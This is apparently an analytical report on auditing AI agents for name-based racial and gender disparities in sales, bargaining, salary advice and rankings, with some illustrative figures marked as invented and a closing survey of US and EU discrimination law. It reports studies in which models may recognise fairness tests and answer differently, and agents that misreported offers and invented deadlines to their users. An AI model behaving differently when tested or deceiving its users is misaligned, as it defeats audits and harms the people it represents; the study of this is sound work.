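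The gap between DaQuan and Jake is $10. Within each column, the gap between Black and white names is $4. The other $6 is the gap between the classes the names suggest, which is the same for both races. A real audit would need many names in each cell and a measure of how often the agent recognizes the race those names are meant to signal. If the agent often failed to recognize names like Jabari as Black, the measured gap in the second column would be too small.

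The auditor can also add facts to both buyers' messages and see how much of the gap remains. The facts should be the ones that matter to the decision. A stated degree did not stop people from guessing class in the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, so a stated budget is a better test of whether guesses about money explain a price. These results are invented:

| What both messages contain | Washington's price minus Becker's |
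|---|---|
| Name only | $10 |
| Name and an irrelevant fact, such as a favourite cycling route | $10 |
| Name and the same budget | $4 |
| Name and the same record of 40 completed purchases | $7 |
| Name, budget and record | $1 |

The irrelevant fact shows that a longer message does not shrink the gap by itself. Guesses about budgets seem to account for $6 and guesses about reliability for $3, which leaves $1 unexplained. The parts will not always add up this way. If guesses about reliability matter only when the agent also guesses that a buyer is poor, stating either fact could remove most of the gap.

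A stated budget might also close the gap only because the agent then considers nothing else, as happened when Gui and Toubia's simulated customers were given a competitor's price. An agent that asks every buyer to pay exactly the budget they mention will treat Becker and Washington alike. The auditor can check for this by changing the bicycle's condition and seeing whether the price changes too.

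Information about past conduct is especially useful because a real marketplace could supply it. The auditor should randomly give buyers a good record, a poor record or none, and measure deposits as well as prices. If a good record removes Washington's extra deposit, the agent was probably guessing about his reliability. If the agent waives the deposit for Becker after ten completed purchases but still asks Washington for one after the same number, it is giving the same record less weight when it is Washington's. Because whether the agent asks for a deposit is a yes-or-no outcome, the records should vary widely in quality to address the unequal-variance objection.

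## Does the form of the test change the answer?

An auditor might ask an agent to rate Becker's and Washington's offers for the bicycle one at a time, then ask it to rank them side by side, and find that Washington gets the higher rating but the lower rank. The names and offers are the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the form of the question. A question can create a disparity by making the agent choose between equal offers, or hide one by letting it give everyone the same answer. A model may also recognize two messages that differ only in a name as a discrimination test and answer them differently from ordinary requests.

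### Ratings, rankings and shares of $10,000

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among several appeals. Dividing the money is close to a dictator game, except that the model keeps nothing and chooses among several recipients.

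The table compares each group of names with white names, averaged over the 14 models.

| Names | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (could be chance) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

Only Asian names show a clear reversal, and the effects are small. A difference of 0.09 points is about one extra point in every 11 ratings, and a difference of 0.067 places is about one place in every 15 rankings. The models always rated appeals one at a time and ranked them in groups, so the reversal could come from the type of answer or from seeing the other appeals.

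When the models divided money, the results depended on whether the claimants all told the same story. In matched sets they did, and only their names differed. The typical model split the money equally in all of these sets, although Grok 4.20 did so in only about a third of those that varied race. In varied sets, each claimant told a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that every group told every story equally often. The typical model then split the money equally in only 2% of the sets that varied race. The average gap between white names and other names was $36 in matched sets and $121 in varied ones.

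Part of that increase may be noise, which equal splits do not contain. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the gap between two groups varies from set to set with a standard deviation of $500, even after the rotation removes the effect of the stories. Over 120 sets, a model with no racial disparity would still show an average gap of about $36 in one direction or the other.

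Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise a test, they may respond to a resemblance to bias tests in their training data without inferring the prompt's purpose, or they may be right to treat equal needs equally. To support the first two, Lukk notes that the models rarely split money equally when matched appeals differed in the cause of the hardship instead of the name. But a cause such as drinking can seem relevant to who should get help, so this comparison doesn't show that the models treat race differently from other irrelevant details.

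### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal extends to job applications, credit applications and emergency patients. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI). The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it in a group of four cases. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings, but Lukk did not.

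None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered three fields, four groups and three forms of question, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, yes-or-no decisions favoured white names over Black names by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The main test was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

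As in Lukk, Black names still received higher ratings than white names, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending, about half of Lukk's difference. The lending result has an uncorrected *p*-value of roughly 0.003, which is above the threshold of about 0.0014 after correcting for 36 comparisons. A small advantage for Black names in ratings remains plausible.

### What the equivalence tests exclude

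Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether any disparity was smaller than the ones Lukk reported. For hiring ratings, they ruled out a difference between Black and white names larger than 0.084 points, just inside their margin of 0.090. Their estimates for lending and triage ratings were also precise enough to rule out a difference of 0.090 points.

The first round of hiring rankings was too imprecise to support that conclusion. After seeing those results, Vohra and Ravikiran expanded the set of rankings to five times its original size, as they disclosed, which lowered the limit to 0.052 places, inside a margin of 0.067. In lending and triage, the smallest disparities their rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty of 0.067 places could have gone unnoticed. They also could not distinguish the smallest disparity they planted from zero, though they recovered a large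 one of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48.

The margin for rankings also comes from a different group than the one tested. Lukk found the 0.067-place penalty for claimants with Asian names and no penalty for those with Black names. The equivalence test compared job applicants with Black and white names, so it rules out a penalty that large for Black applicants but not for Asian applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's appeals on their five models and found differences in the same directions as Lukk's. Ratings favoured Black names by 0.193 points, and rankings disadvantaged Asian names by 0.064 places. Both differences could be due to chance, so they are only weak evidence that something about the charity appeals caused the original results.

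Forcing models to rank identical appeals may have contributed to Lukk's ranking penalty, but probably doesn't explain most of it. In Vohra and Ravikiran's reanalysis of Lukk's data, the penalty for Asian names was 0.050 places in matched sets and 0.075 in varied sets, where the appeals differed and the models almost never tried to give ties.

### The advantage of being first

In Vohra and Ravikiran's varied sets, the application listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between groups of names in the same rankings was 0.049. Order mattered at least about as much as the names, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

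Order can matter far more when nothing else distinguishes the options. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools. When both listings were neutral, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in only 21%. Matched audits create the same situation because only the name differs. If Becker always came first, a model that prefers the first option would seem to favour him, and one that prefers the second would seem to penalise him.

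In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), telling shopping agents to ignore the order of products did not significantly reduce the effect of a product's position. In the simulated markets of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents strongly preferred the first proposal to arrive, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. An auditor therefore has to vary both list order and the order in which messages arrive.

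Putting each buyer first equally often prevents order from creating a false disparity, but it can also hide an agent's preference for whoever comes first. An agent that always sells to the first buyer would choose each one half the time, just like an agent that weighed their offers and found them equal. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn about this problem in tests of shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. Reporting the results separately for each position reveals the preference.

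Buecheler and colleagues also show that a model can choose almost the same way whether its preference is weak or strong. They added sales claims, such as a product's popularity, to one of two otherwise similar products. At equal prices, each of six kinds of claim led the model to choose that product at least 95% of the time. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time, which took an increase of 1.6% for the weakest of the six claims and 21.4% for the strongest.

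The bicycle audit could use the same method. If both men offer $100 and the agent sells to Becker 98% of the time, the size of its preference is still unknown. It could be a few cents, just enough to break a tie, or it could be $15. To measure it, the auditor can raise Washington's offer until the agent chooses each man equally often. If that happens at $103, the disparity is $3.

### Does the model recognise the test?

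Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their own earlier requests in new sessions and asked what the requests were for. One version of the question offered five answers, including routine processing, a test of decision quality and "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and another let the models answer in their own words. The table shows how often the models identified a fairness test and how often they had ranked all the applications in a set equally.

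| What the model had seen | All tied | Fairness test, multiple choice | Fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |
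| One application | – | 50% | 0% |

Multiple choice overstates recognition because it suggests an answer that the model might not have thought of. This is clearest in the fourth row, where the sets were placebos with no racial or gender contrast to detect, yet the models called 74% of them fairness tests. An auditor who asked only about the varied sets with different races might have concluded that the models recognized 70% of them as fairness tests.

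The open question is also imperfect, since a model may notice something without mentioning it. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two figures as upper and lower limits. Both figures are based on how a model describes a request afterwards, which may not show what influenced its original answer.

The ties are also weaker evidence of caution about race than they first appear, because the models tied applications that differed only in a hobby just as consistently as those that differed only in a name associated with race. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer when the applications are equally good. The models also recognised both kinds of matched set equally often, so the experiment can't show whether recognition affected the ties.

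Other evidence shows that test-like wording can change a model's answer. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models descriptions such as "a person with a moustache" and measured which pronoun the models would use next. When the prompt contained instructions or mentioned gender, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". Small changes to the prompts of two published bias tests also changed their results, sometimes reversing the direction of the bias. Recording only the pronoun a model chose exaggerated these shifts compared with measuring each pronoun's probability, because a small change in probability can change the choice.

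The models may have detected that they were being tested, though Gao and Kreiss don't conclude this, or they may simply have learned to associate certain wording with certain answers. In either case, the disparity an audit measures may not match the one in ordinary use.

Examining a model's internal activity doesn't necessarily settle the question. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to separate test questions from ordinary requests. The classifier mostly learned to recognise layout. It labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. That figure fell to 7.2% when the training examples included test questions and ordinary requests in both layouts.

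If models' recognition of the test were masking a large racial disparity, names might reveal it better than explicit labels, which make the subject of the test obvious. Young and Matthews used both in their pain audit, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their second study was statistically significant after correction. This is evidence against a large hidden disparity in pain ratings, but it is weaker evidence about treatment, because their estimates for opioid decisions were much less precise.

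### Why textbook games are poor disguises

Many game prompts state that the model is in an experiment. The standard instructions in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural tests for language models, begin "You are a player who is playing an economics game." If the prompt then introduces partners named Becker and Washington in otherwise identical games, the model has a second sign that it is being tested.

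A familiar game may also prompt a standard answer that is the same for every partner. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game under varied instructions. Most models tended to split the money equally, and versions of DeepSeek and Claude rarely did anything else. An agent that gives both men $5 because an equal split is the standard answer might still ask them for different prices in a sale.

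The agent's background instructions can also change its generosity. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini gave away more when Einwiller and colleagues replaced a short instruction to be a helpful assistant with the longer instructions used by DeepSeek's assistant. Gemini was also far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". A result from a plain game prompt may therefore not apply to an agent with a company's own instructions.

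Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open models in several games. In the prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation rate from 85% to 27%, though the payoffs were the same. A paired audit would use the same order for both partners, but its result could still depend on which order the auditor picked. A model that almost always cooperates has little room to favour one partner, and the other order might bring its cooperation rate closer to the middle of the range, where a difference could show.

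Bin Tareaf also changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100. A player who wants the most points should then reject anything below 40. Only the one model trained for reasoning did so consistently. Another accepted every offer, including 10 points. Equal treatment by a model like that is little evidence of fairness, because nothing about the offer affects its answer. Whether a model could name the game did not predict how it played, so asking a model if it recognizes the game cannot replace changing the payoffs and checking whether it responds.

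### Hiding the comparison in ordinary sales

An audit of the bicycle seller can avoid many of these problems by using ordinary sales messages, sent one at a time if that is how the agent normally answers buyers. A single message doesn't show that the agent's reply will be compared with its reply to another name. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models shown a single application never described it in their own words as a fairness test.

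If the agent sees several buyers at once, the audit should vary features the agent may lawfully consider, such as the offer and the collection time, along with the names. A balanced design gives each group every combination of feature and position equally often. The table shows a small example with two buyers per inbox. The prices the agent asks for are invented.

| Inbox | Listed first | Listed second | Washington's price minus Becker's |
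|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Becker, collects today: $100 | Washington, collects Saturday: $109 | +$9 |
| 2 | Washington, collects today: $104 | Becker, collects Saturday: $105 | −$1 |
| 3 | Becker, collects Saturday: $103 | Washington, collects today: $106 | +$3 |
| 4 | Washington, collects Saturday: $107 | Becker, collects today: $102 | +$5 |

This agent asks the first buyer for $2 less, a buyer who collects today for $3 less, and Washington for $4 more. In a single inbox, it could ask Washington for as much as $9 more than the other man, or for $1 less. Across all four inboxes, each man is first twice and collects today twice, so those effects cancel and the average gap is $4. A real audit would replace the two men with many names from each group and vary the messages more.

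The offers should range from clearly good to clearly poor, with plenty in between. An agent may accept every high offer and reject every low one, whoever makes it, and treat people differently only when the decision is close. Gao and Kreiss also suggest borrowing filler items from psychology, which here could be messages about other goods that are left out of the comparison.

Varying the offers can make the disparity harder to measure. In their hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out only differences larger than 0.174 places with the first 150 varied sets, compared with 0.052 after they had collected 750.

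Some inboxes should be placebos, with the same variety of offers but names from only one group. These can expose false disparities and show how often the agent describes an inbox as a fairness test when there are no groups to compare. If it describes 5% of placebo inboxes and 6% of real ones that way, it probably isn't detecting the racial comparison.

The agent should act through the same tools as in real sales, such as functions that send an offer, request a deposit or reserve the bicycle. Vohra and Ravikiran had their models submit some yes-or-no decisions and rankings through function calls, and again found no detectable racial difference in hiring. But those functions only recorded answers to the same questions. A deployed seller might quote both men $100 and then call the deposit function only for Washington. An audit that asked for a price in text would miss that difference.

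The test should also use the same reasoning setting as the deployed agent. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009, while the recognition rate barely changed. This was an exploratory test in one field, so it doesn't show that reasoning generally reduces disparities. But an auditor who switched reasoning off to save money could measure a disparity that the deployed agent doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

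## Does an agent bargain less well for some users?

An agent that bargains for someone usually knows more about that person than about the partner. It may have the user's name, job, emails and past conversations, but often has only the partner's name from the end of a message. Suppose that Becker and Washington are now users instead of partners, and that each sells the same kind of bicycle through the same model. Becker gets $104 on average, and Washington gets $97.

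Washington's own agent may have asked for less, or conceded sooner, because of what it knew about him. Or the buyer's side may have bargained harder after seeing his name, perhaps following GPT-4's advice to offer Black sellers less. Washington loses $7 either way, but hiding his name from buyers would help only if the buyer's side caused the gap.

### Telling the two sides different names

An auditor can separate these causes by showing the two agents different names for the same seller. The seller's agent gets one name in its instructions, and a program replaces that name in every message the agent sends, so the buyer's agent can see a different one. The seller is the user for one agent and the partner for the other, so the auditor can vary user identity and partner identity independently. The average prices below are invented.

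| Name in the seller's agent's instructions | Buyer's agent sees Becker | Buyer's agent sees Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Becker | $104 | $101 |
| Washington | $100 | $97 |

The price falls by $4 in either column when the seller's agent believes it is working for Washington, and by $3 in either row when the buyer's agent believes it is dealing with him. Ordinary sales fill only the top left and bottom right cells, so sales records would show the $7 gap but not how much of it comes from each agent.

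The parts of the gap may not simply add together. If the bottom right price were $92, the total gap would be $12, and $5 of it would appear only when both agents see the name Washington. For example, his agent might concede more readily when it sees his name, but only if the buyer pushes for a lower price. The buyer's name could matter too, and varying it would require eight cells instead of four.

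Replacing a user's name doesn't hide everything about them. In *When Agents Shop for You*, a model shopped for headphones on behalf of people such as a graduate student and a travelling consultant. Their profiles were meant to imply budgets from $50 to $500 without stating them. For every extra $100 in the implied budget, a model that read the conversation estimated that the buyer would pay about $100 more. Deleting all mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions barely changed this, because the way the agent shopped still revealed the budget. When the agent had only a secret dollar limit and no profile, the estimate rose by just $21 per $100.

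Those profiles differed in wealth, not race or gender, and no seller used the estimates to set a price. But a seller's agent could, in the same way, reveal that its user needs money quickly. In the crossed design, the buyer's reaction to such a hint counts towards the $4 because the seller's agent prompted it. To isolate that reaction, an auditor can repeat the test with agents that exchange only prices.

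### What models tell users to ask for

Most of the evidence about the user's own agent comes from salary advice, where the model recommends a figure but no employer responds. An agent negotiating a salary needs a figure for its opening demand, so a lower recommendation could lead to a lower demand, but neither of the two main studies tested this.

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked models what salary a user should request for a junior or senior "Specialist" post in Denver. The jobs covered five fields, including law, medicine and engineering. Each prompt began by stating the user's sex, ethnicity or migration status (expatriate, migrant or refugee). Each model answered every version of the prompt 30 times with moderate randomness (a temperature of 0.6).

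The researchers then compared the figures for each pair of labels within a category, such as men and women or refugees and expatriates. This gave 100 comparisons per model.

| Model | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 34 of 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 Plus | 30 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26 of 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 21 of 100 |

In many of the comparisons, women got substantially lower figures than men. Figures were also lower for people of colour and Hispanic people, and refugees mostly got less than expatriates. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about five significant differences per model.

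The job titles were broad, however. A "Senior Specialist in Medicine" could be a laboratory technician or a surgeon, and a model that associates the title with different jobs for men and women will recommend different salaries. The gap would then resemble the one in GPT-4's advice about an undescribed bicycle. The same study had models mark users' answers to exam questions. Every significant difference there favoured women, whose answers the models accepted more often, even when the answers were wrong. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models simply rate women lower.

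Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, specified the job more closely. In their first study, they made 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice, modelled on what professionals had asked an AI coaching tool. The user was a man or woman, aged 35 or 45, working as a marketing manager, information systems manager or management consultant. The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720), and men got the higher figure in all six combinations of job and age.

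Born and colleagues preregistered the second study, which conveyed gender through first names and pronouns. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models, and all four recommended more for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. In standard deviations, the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. The average gap was $5,820, but they put little weight on it because the models differ so much.

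The confidence interval for that average, $5,547 to $6,092, is about as narrow as one from 80,000 independent answers would be, so it probably understates how much the gap would change with other names. All the names in the study were stereotypically white. But the figures were lower for women both when gender was stated explicitly and when a first name implied it, so the choice of names is unlikely to explain the gap.

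Not every cue has this effect. When Kearney and colleagues let models pick up users' identities from earlier conversations, Llama 3 70B recommended higher salaries to women than to men.

### Bargaining for different things

The models also gave men and women different advice about what else to negotiate. In the first study by Born and colleagues, 80% of the recommendations to ask for childcare support went to women, and 89% of those about working with clients went to men. In the second study, the models ranked 25 terms of employment by priority. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank a term higher for women.

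| Term | Odds ratio, women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

An odds ratio of 0.61 means that if stock options made the top five in half of the lists for men, they would do so in about 38% of the lists for women. Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, and only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly each term suggests a caregiver or a breadwinner. In line with a familiar stereotype, the terms ranked higher for women were mostly those the adults associated with caregivers. The prompts included nothing about children or what the user wanted.

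A salary gap is harder to interpret when an agent negotiates a whole job offer. Suppose an agent gives up $5,000 of salary to get two days a week of remote work for a woman who never asked for it, and makes no such trade for a man. She loses $4,000 if the remote days are worth $1,000 to her, but gains $2,000 if they are worth $7,000. In the second case, the man's agent may have missed a good deal. Auditors should therefore specify what each term is worth to the user, use the same values for every name, and compare the total value of the deals.

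### Gaps that need no knowledge of the user

Users can also get unequal results from agents that know nothing about who they are. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained directly in the same setting.

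The researchers also had agents bargain with many different counterparts and found that the results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. *Agentic Interactions* reports that users' gender and personality explained a substantial part of the differences, even though the agents had no access to this information. Some patterns were the reverse of those seen when people bargained directly.

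The agents could not have responded to a stated gender, so the differences must have come through the instructions. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what the user actually wants, and they found that it varied with the type of person. A paired audit of names would miss this variation because it gives the agent the same instructions for every user.

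Project Deal, the market among Anthropic's employees, suggests that results depend on the strength of the model instead. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. Because the models were assigned at random, the participants' identities do not plausibly explain these gaps.

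Users' instructions seemed to matter little. Users who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell significantly more often or buy for significantly less, which Anthropic acknowledges is in some tension with the results of Imas and colleagues. But the estimates are imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, and the *p*-value of 0.778 implies a standard error of about $2, so the true effect could easily be a saving as large as the one from having Opus as the agent.

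Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item. Anthropic attributes almost all of this to the asking prices they gave in their interviews, which were about $26 higher than other sellers'. Some of these sellers may have had better goods. But an asking price is also an instruction to the agent, so if one group of users tends to name lower prices for the same goods, its agents can sell for less while doing exactly what those users asked.

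Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, examined how well agents understood their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. An agent then traded for them. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking matched theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly.

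A short interview may capture some users' preferences better than others'. If agents matched 65% of men's preferences and 57% of women's, women would tend to end up with books they liked less, even if every agent traded equally well. Neither project was designed to compare groups of users, but an auditor could easily calculate this match rate for each group.

Anthropic also reran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But Anthropic supplied these instructions, and they may have varied less than the ones ordinary users write. That could explain part of the disagreement with Imas and colleagues.

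Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes another study that found very large differences in bargaining skill between AI agents. These differences can create gaps between groups if some groups have less access to the better agents. Suppose 60% of sellers in Becker's group and 40% of those in Washington's pay for the stronger agent, and it earns them $2.68 more per sale, as Opus did. Washington's group would then earn about $0.54 less per sale on average, even though no agent took names into account.

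### Separating names, instructions and models

An audit can separate these causes by changing them one at a time. The auditor collects instructions from many men and women, removes their names, and attaches male and female names at random. The same model then follows each set of instructions to bargain with the same scripted employer.

Suppose that women's agents ordinarily settle for salaries $6,000 lower than men's. If the gap falls to $4,500 when everyone has the same model, unequal access to good models accounts for $1,500. If changing only the name on a set of instructions from a man's to a woman's lowers the salary by $1,500, the remaining $3,000 comes from differences in the instructions.

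Part of that $3,000 may still be a reaction to the user's identity. Instructions that mention a pregnancy or a wife suggest the user's gender even without a name, and the agent may lower its demands as a result. The auditor can check by reducing each set of instructions to its goals, prices and limits. If the $3,000 gap shrinks a lot, the agent was probably responding to the details that were removed. If it doesn't, the women in this example asked their agents for less, or for different things.

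An auditor should also script the user's replies and keep them the same under every name. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult, over seven games and eight models. Agents earned 13.7% more on average when the user took an active part, about 7% more when the user gave guidance only at the start, and nothing extra when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The study didn't vary who the user was, but it shows that two users with the same goals can get different results because one of them answers more fully.

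The conversation between agent and user is also worth auditing. Pan and colleagues found that in 14.3% of games with an active user, the agent misbehaved towards the user it represented. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and another invented a two-minute deadline to get its user's consent. This misbehaviour was unrelated to how much the agents earned, so an audit of prices would not show whether it happened more often to a user named Washington than to one named Becker.

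## Who is responsible, and what reduces unequal treatment?

Suppose the bicycle's owner tells an agent only to get a good price, and the agent asks Becker for $100 and Washington for $110. If Washington finds out, he might blame the owner, the business that put the agent into service (the deployer), or the developer that trained the model. The law is clear on parts of this case, but most of the rules predate software that can bargain.

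Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, software can make a binding contract for its user even if nobody has read the terms. The owner is therefore a party to the sale and must honour the price, but the Act does not determine who is liable for discrimination. Many discrimination claims require intent, and the owner neither asked for the $10 difference nor knew about it. Courts have not settled whose intent counts when a model chooses the price.

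The deployer can detect unequal treatment more easily than an owner can, because it chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and can compare thousands of replies, while an owner sees only a handful. A shop that sells its own bicycles through an agent is both deployer and seller, so Washington can bring his claim against the shop. A marketplace that provides an agent to private sellers is not a party to the sale, so a claim against it is less certain.

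The developer is furthest from the sale but may have caused the disparity. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that organisations often adopt systems in which others have already made important choices, and that the effects may appear only in use. The American hiring case *Mobley v. Workday* suggests how a claim against a developer might fare. In 2024, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a maker of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. But the court dismissed his claim that the company had discriminated on purpose, and the surviving claims rested on employment laws that don't cover bicycle sales. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from December 9, 2026, won't help Washington either, because they don't impose liability for discrimination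 or purely financial loss alone.

### What the law covers

The rules depend on what the parties are exchanging and who is selling.

| Exchange | Federal law in the United States | European Union law |
|---|---|---|
| A person sells one used bicycle | Section 1981, for race only | Unclear, even if the seller advertises publicly |
| A shop sells bicycles | Section 1981, for race only | Directive 2000/43/EC for racial or ethnic origin, Directive 2004/113/EC for sex |
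| A business lends money | Section 1981 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Both directives, and the AI Act if a system assesses creditworthiness |
| Someone sells or rents out a home | Section 1981 and the Fair Housing Act, which exempts some owners | Both directives, if the offer is public |

Section 1981 of title 42 of the United States Code, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts that white citizens have. It covers contract terms as well as refusals to deal. It applies to private individuals and has no exception for small sales, so someone selling a single bicycle may not charge a buyer more because he is Black. But the Supreme Court requires plaintiffs to prove intent and, since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), to prove that they would have been treated better if not for race.

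A paired audit answers a similar question about the name by showing what price the agent would have quoted if Becker had signed the message. To show that race affected the price, Washington would still have to rule out other things the name suggests, such as social class. He would also have to prove intent, which the audit alone may not do.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers more characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), bars creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance in any aspect of a credit transaction. The act applies to those who regularly offer credit, so a shop that regularly lets customers pay in instalments could break the law if its agent refused this to Washington because of his race. A private owner whose agent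 did the same probably would not.

The Fair Housing Act bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. It exempts some owners who sell a house without a broker or the services of anyone in the business of selling homes. Whether an AI agent from a property website counts as such a service is untested. The exemption doesn't affect Section 1981, which still bars these owners from discriminating by race.

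### The retreat from disparate impact

All three American laws still forbid intentional discrimination. The recent changes in federal policy concern disparate impact, which can arise without intent to discriminate. In April 2025, an executive order made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The CFPB's rule, which took effect in July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The act's text doesn't mention effects, but a 1976 Senate report said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows these claims. The National Urban League and a group of community developers in Massachusetts sued in October to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

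Housing is different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting its regulation on the subject and leaving the question to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) proposed a similar change for organisations that receive its funding. Deleting a regulation would not overturn the Court's decision.

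The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). However, fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing and lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

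This retreat could matter a great deal when agents react to names. If courts treated such a reaction as disparate impact, as Salinas and colleagues do, a lender whose agent unintentionally gave worse terms to people with Black-sounding names would now face little risk from federal agencies. The new policy would change little if courts instead treated it as a reaction to race.

HUD objects that disparate-impact liability makes organisations pay to investigate outcomes they may not know about, and pushes them to treat racial groups differently to even out the results. The first objection applies to agents, because nobody would find the $10 gap without looking for it. The second is weaker here, because a paired audit uses race only in test messages and the deployer can remove the gap by applying the same pricing rule to everyone.

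Auditing may still carry a legal risk for the deployer. If a business finds a gap and keeps using the agent, it can no longer say it didn't know, and a court might be more willing to infer intent to discriminate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act reduces this risk for lenders. If a lender tests itself for discrimination and takes suitable steps to correct any likely violation, the Act generally prevents regulators and applicants from using the results against it. A paired audit of a lending agent seems to qualify for this protection, but a bicycle shop's audit of its prices does not.

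### European rules on price and ethnic origin

Intent matters less in the European Union. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) applies Directive 2000/43/EC to an imaginary online bookshop that sets prices by location to increase its profit. The shop unintentionally charges 20% more in streets where most residents are Roma. This may be indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. It is not direct discrimination, because the shop's reason has nothing to do with ethnic origin. The shop would have to show that it had a legitimate aim and that its method was appropriate and necessary. Zuiderveen Borgesius finds arguments for treating profit as a legitimate aim, but the Court of Justice has given little guidance.

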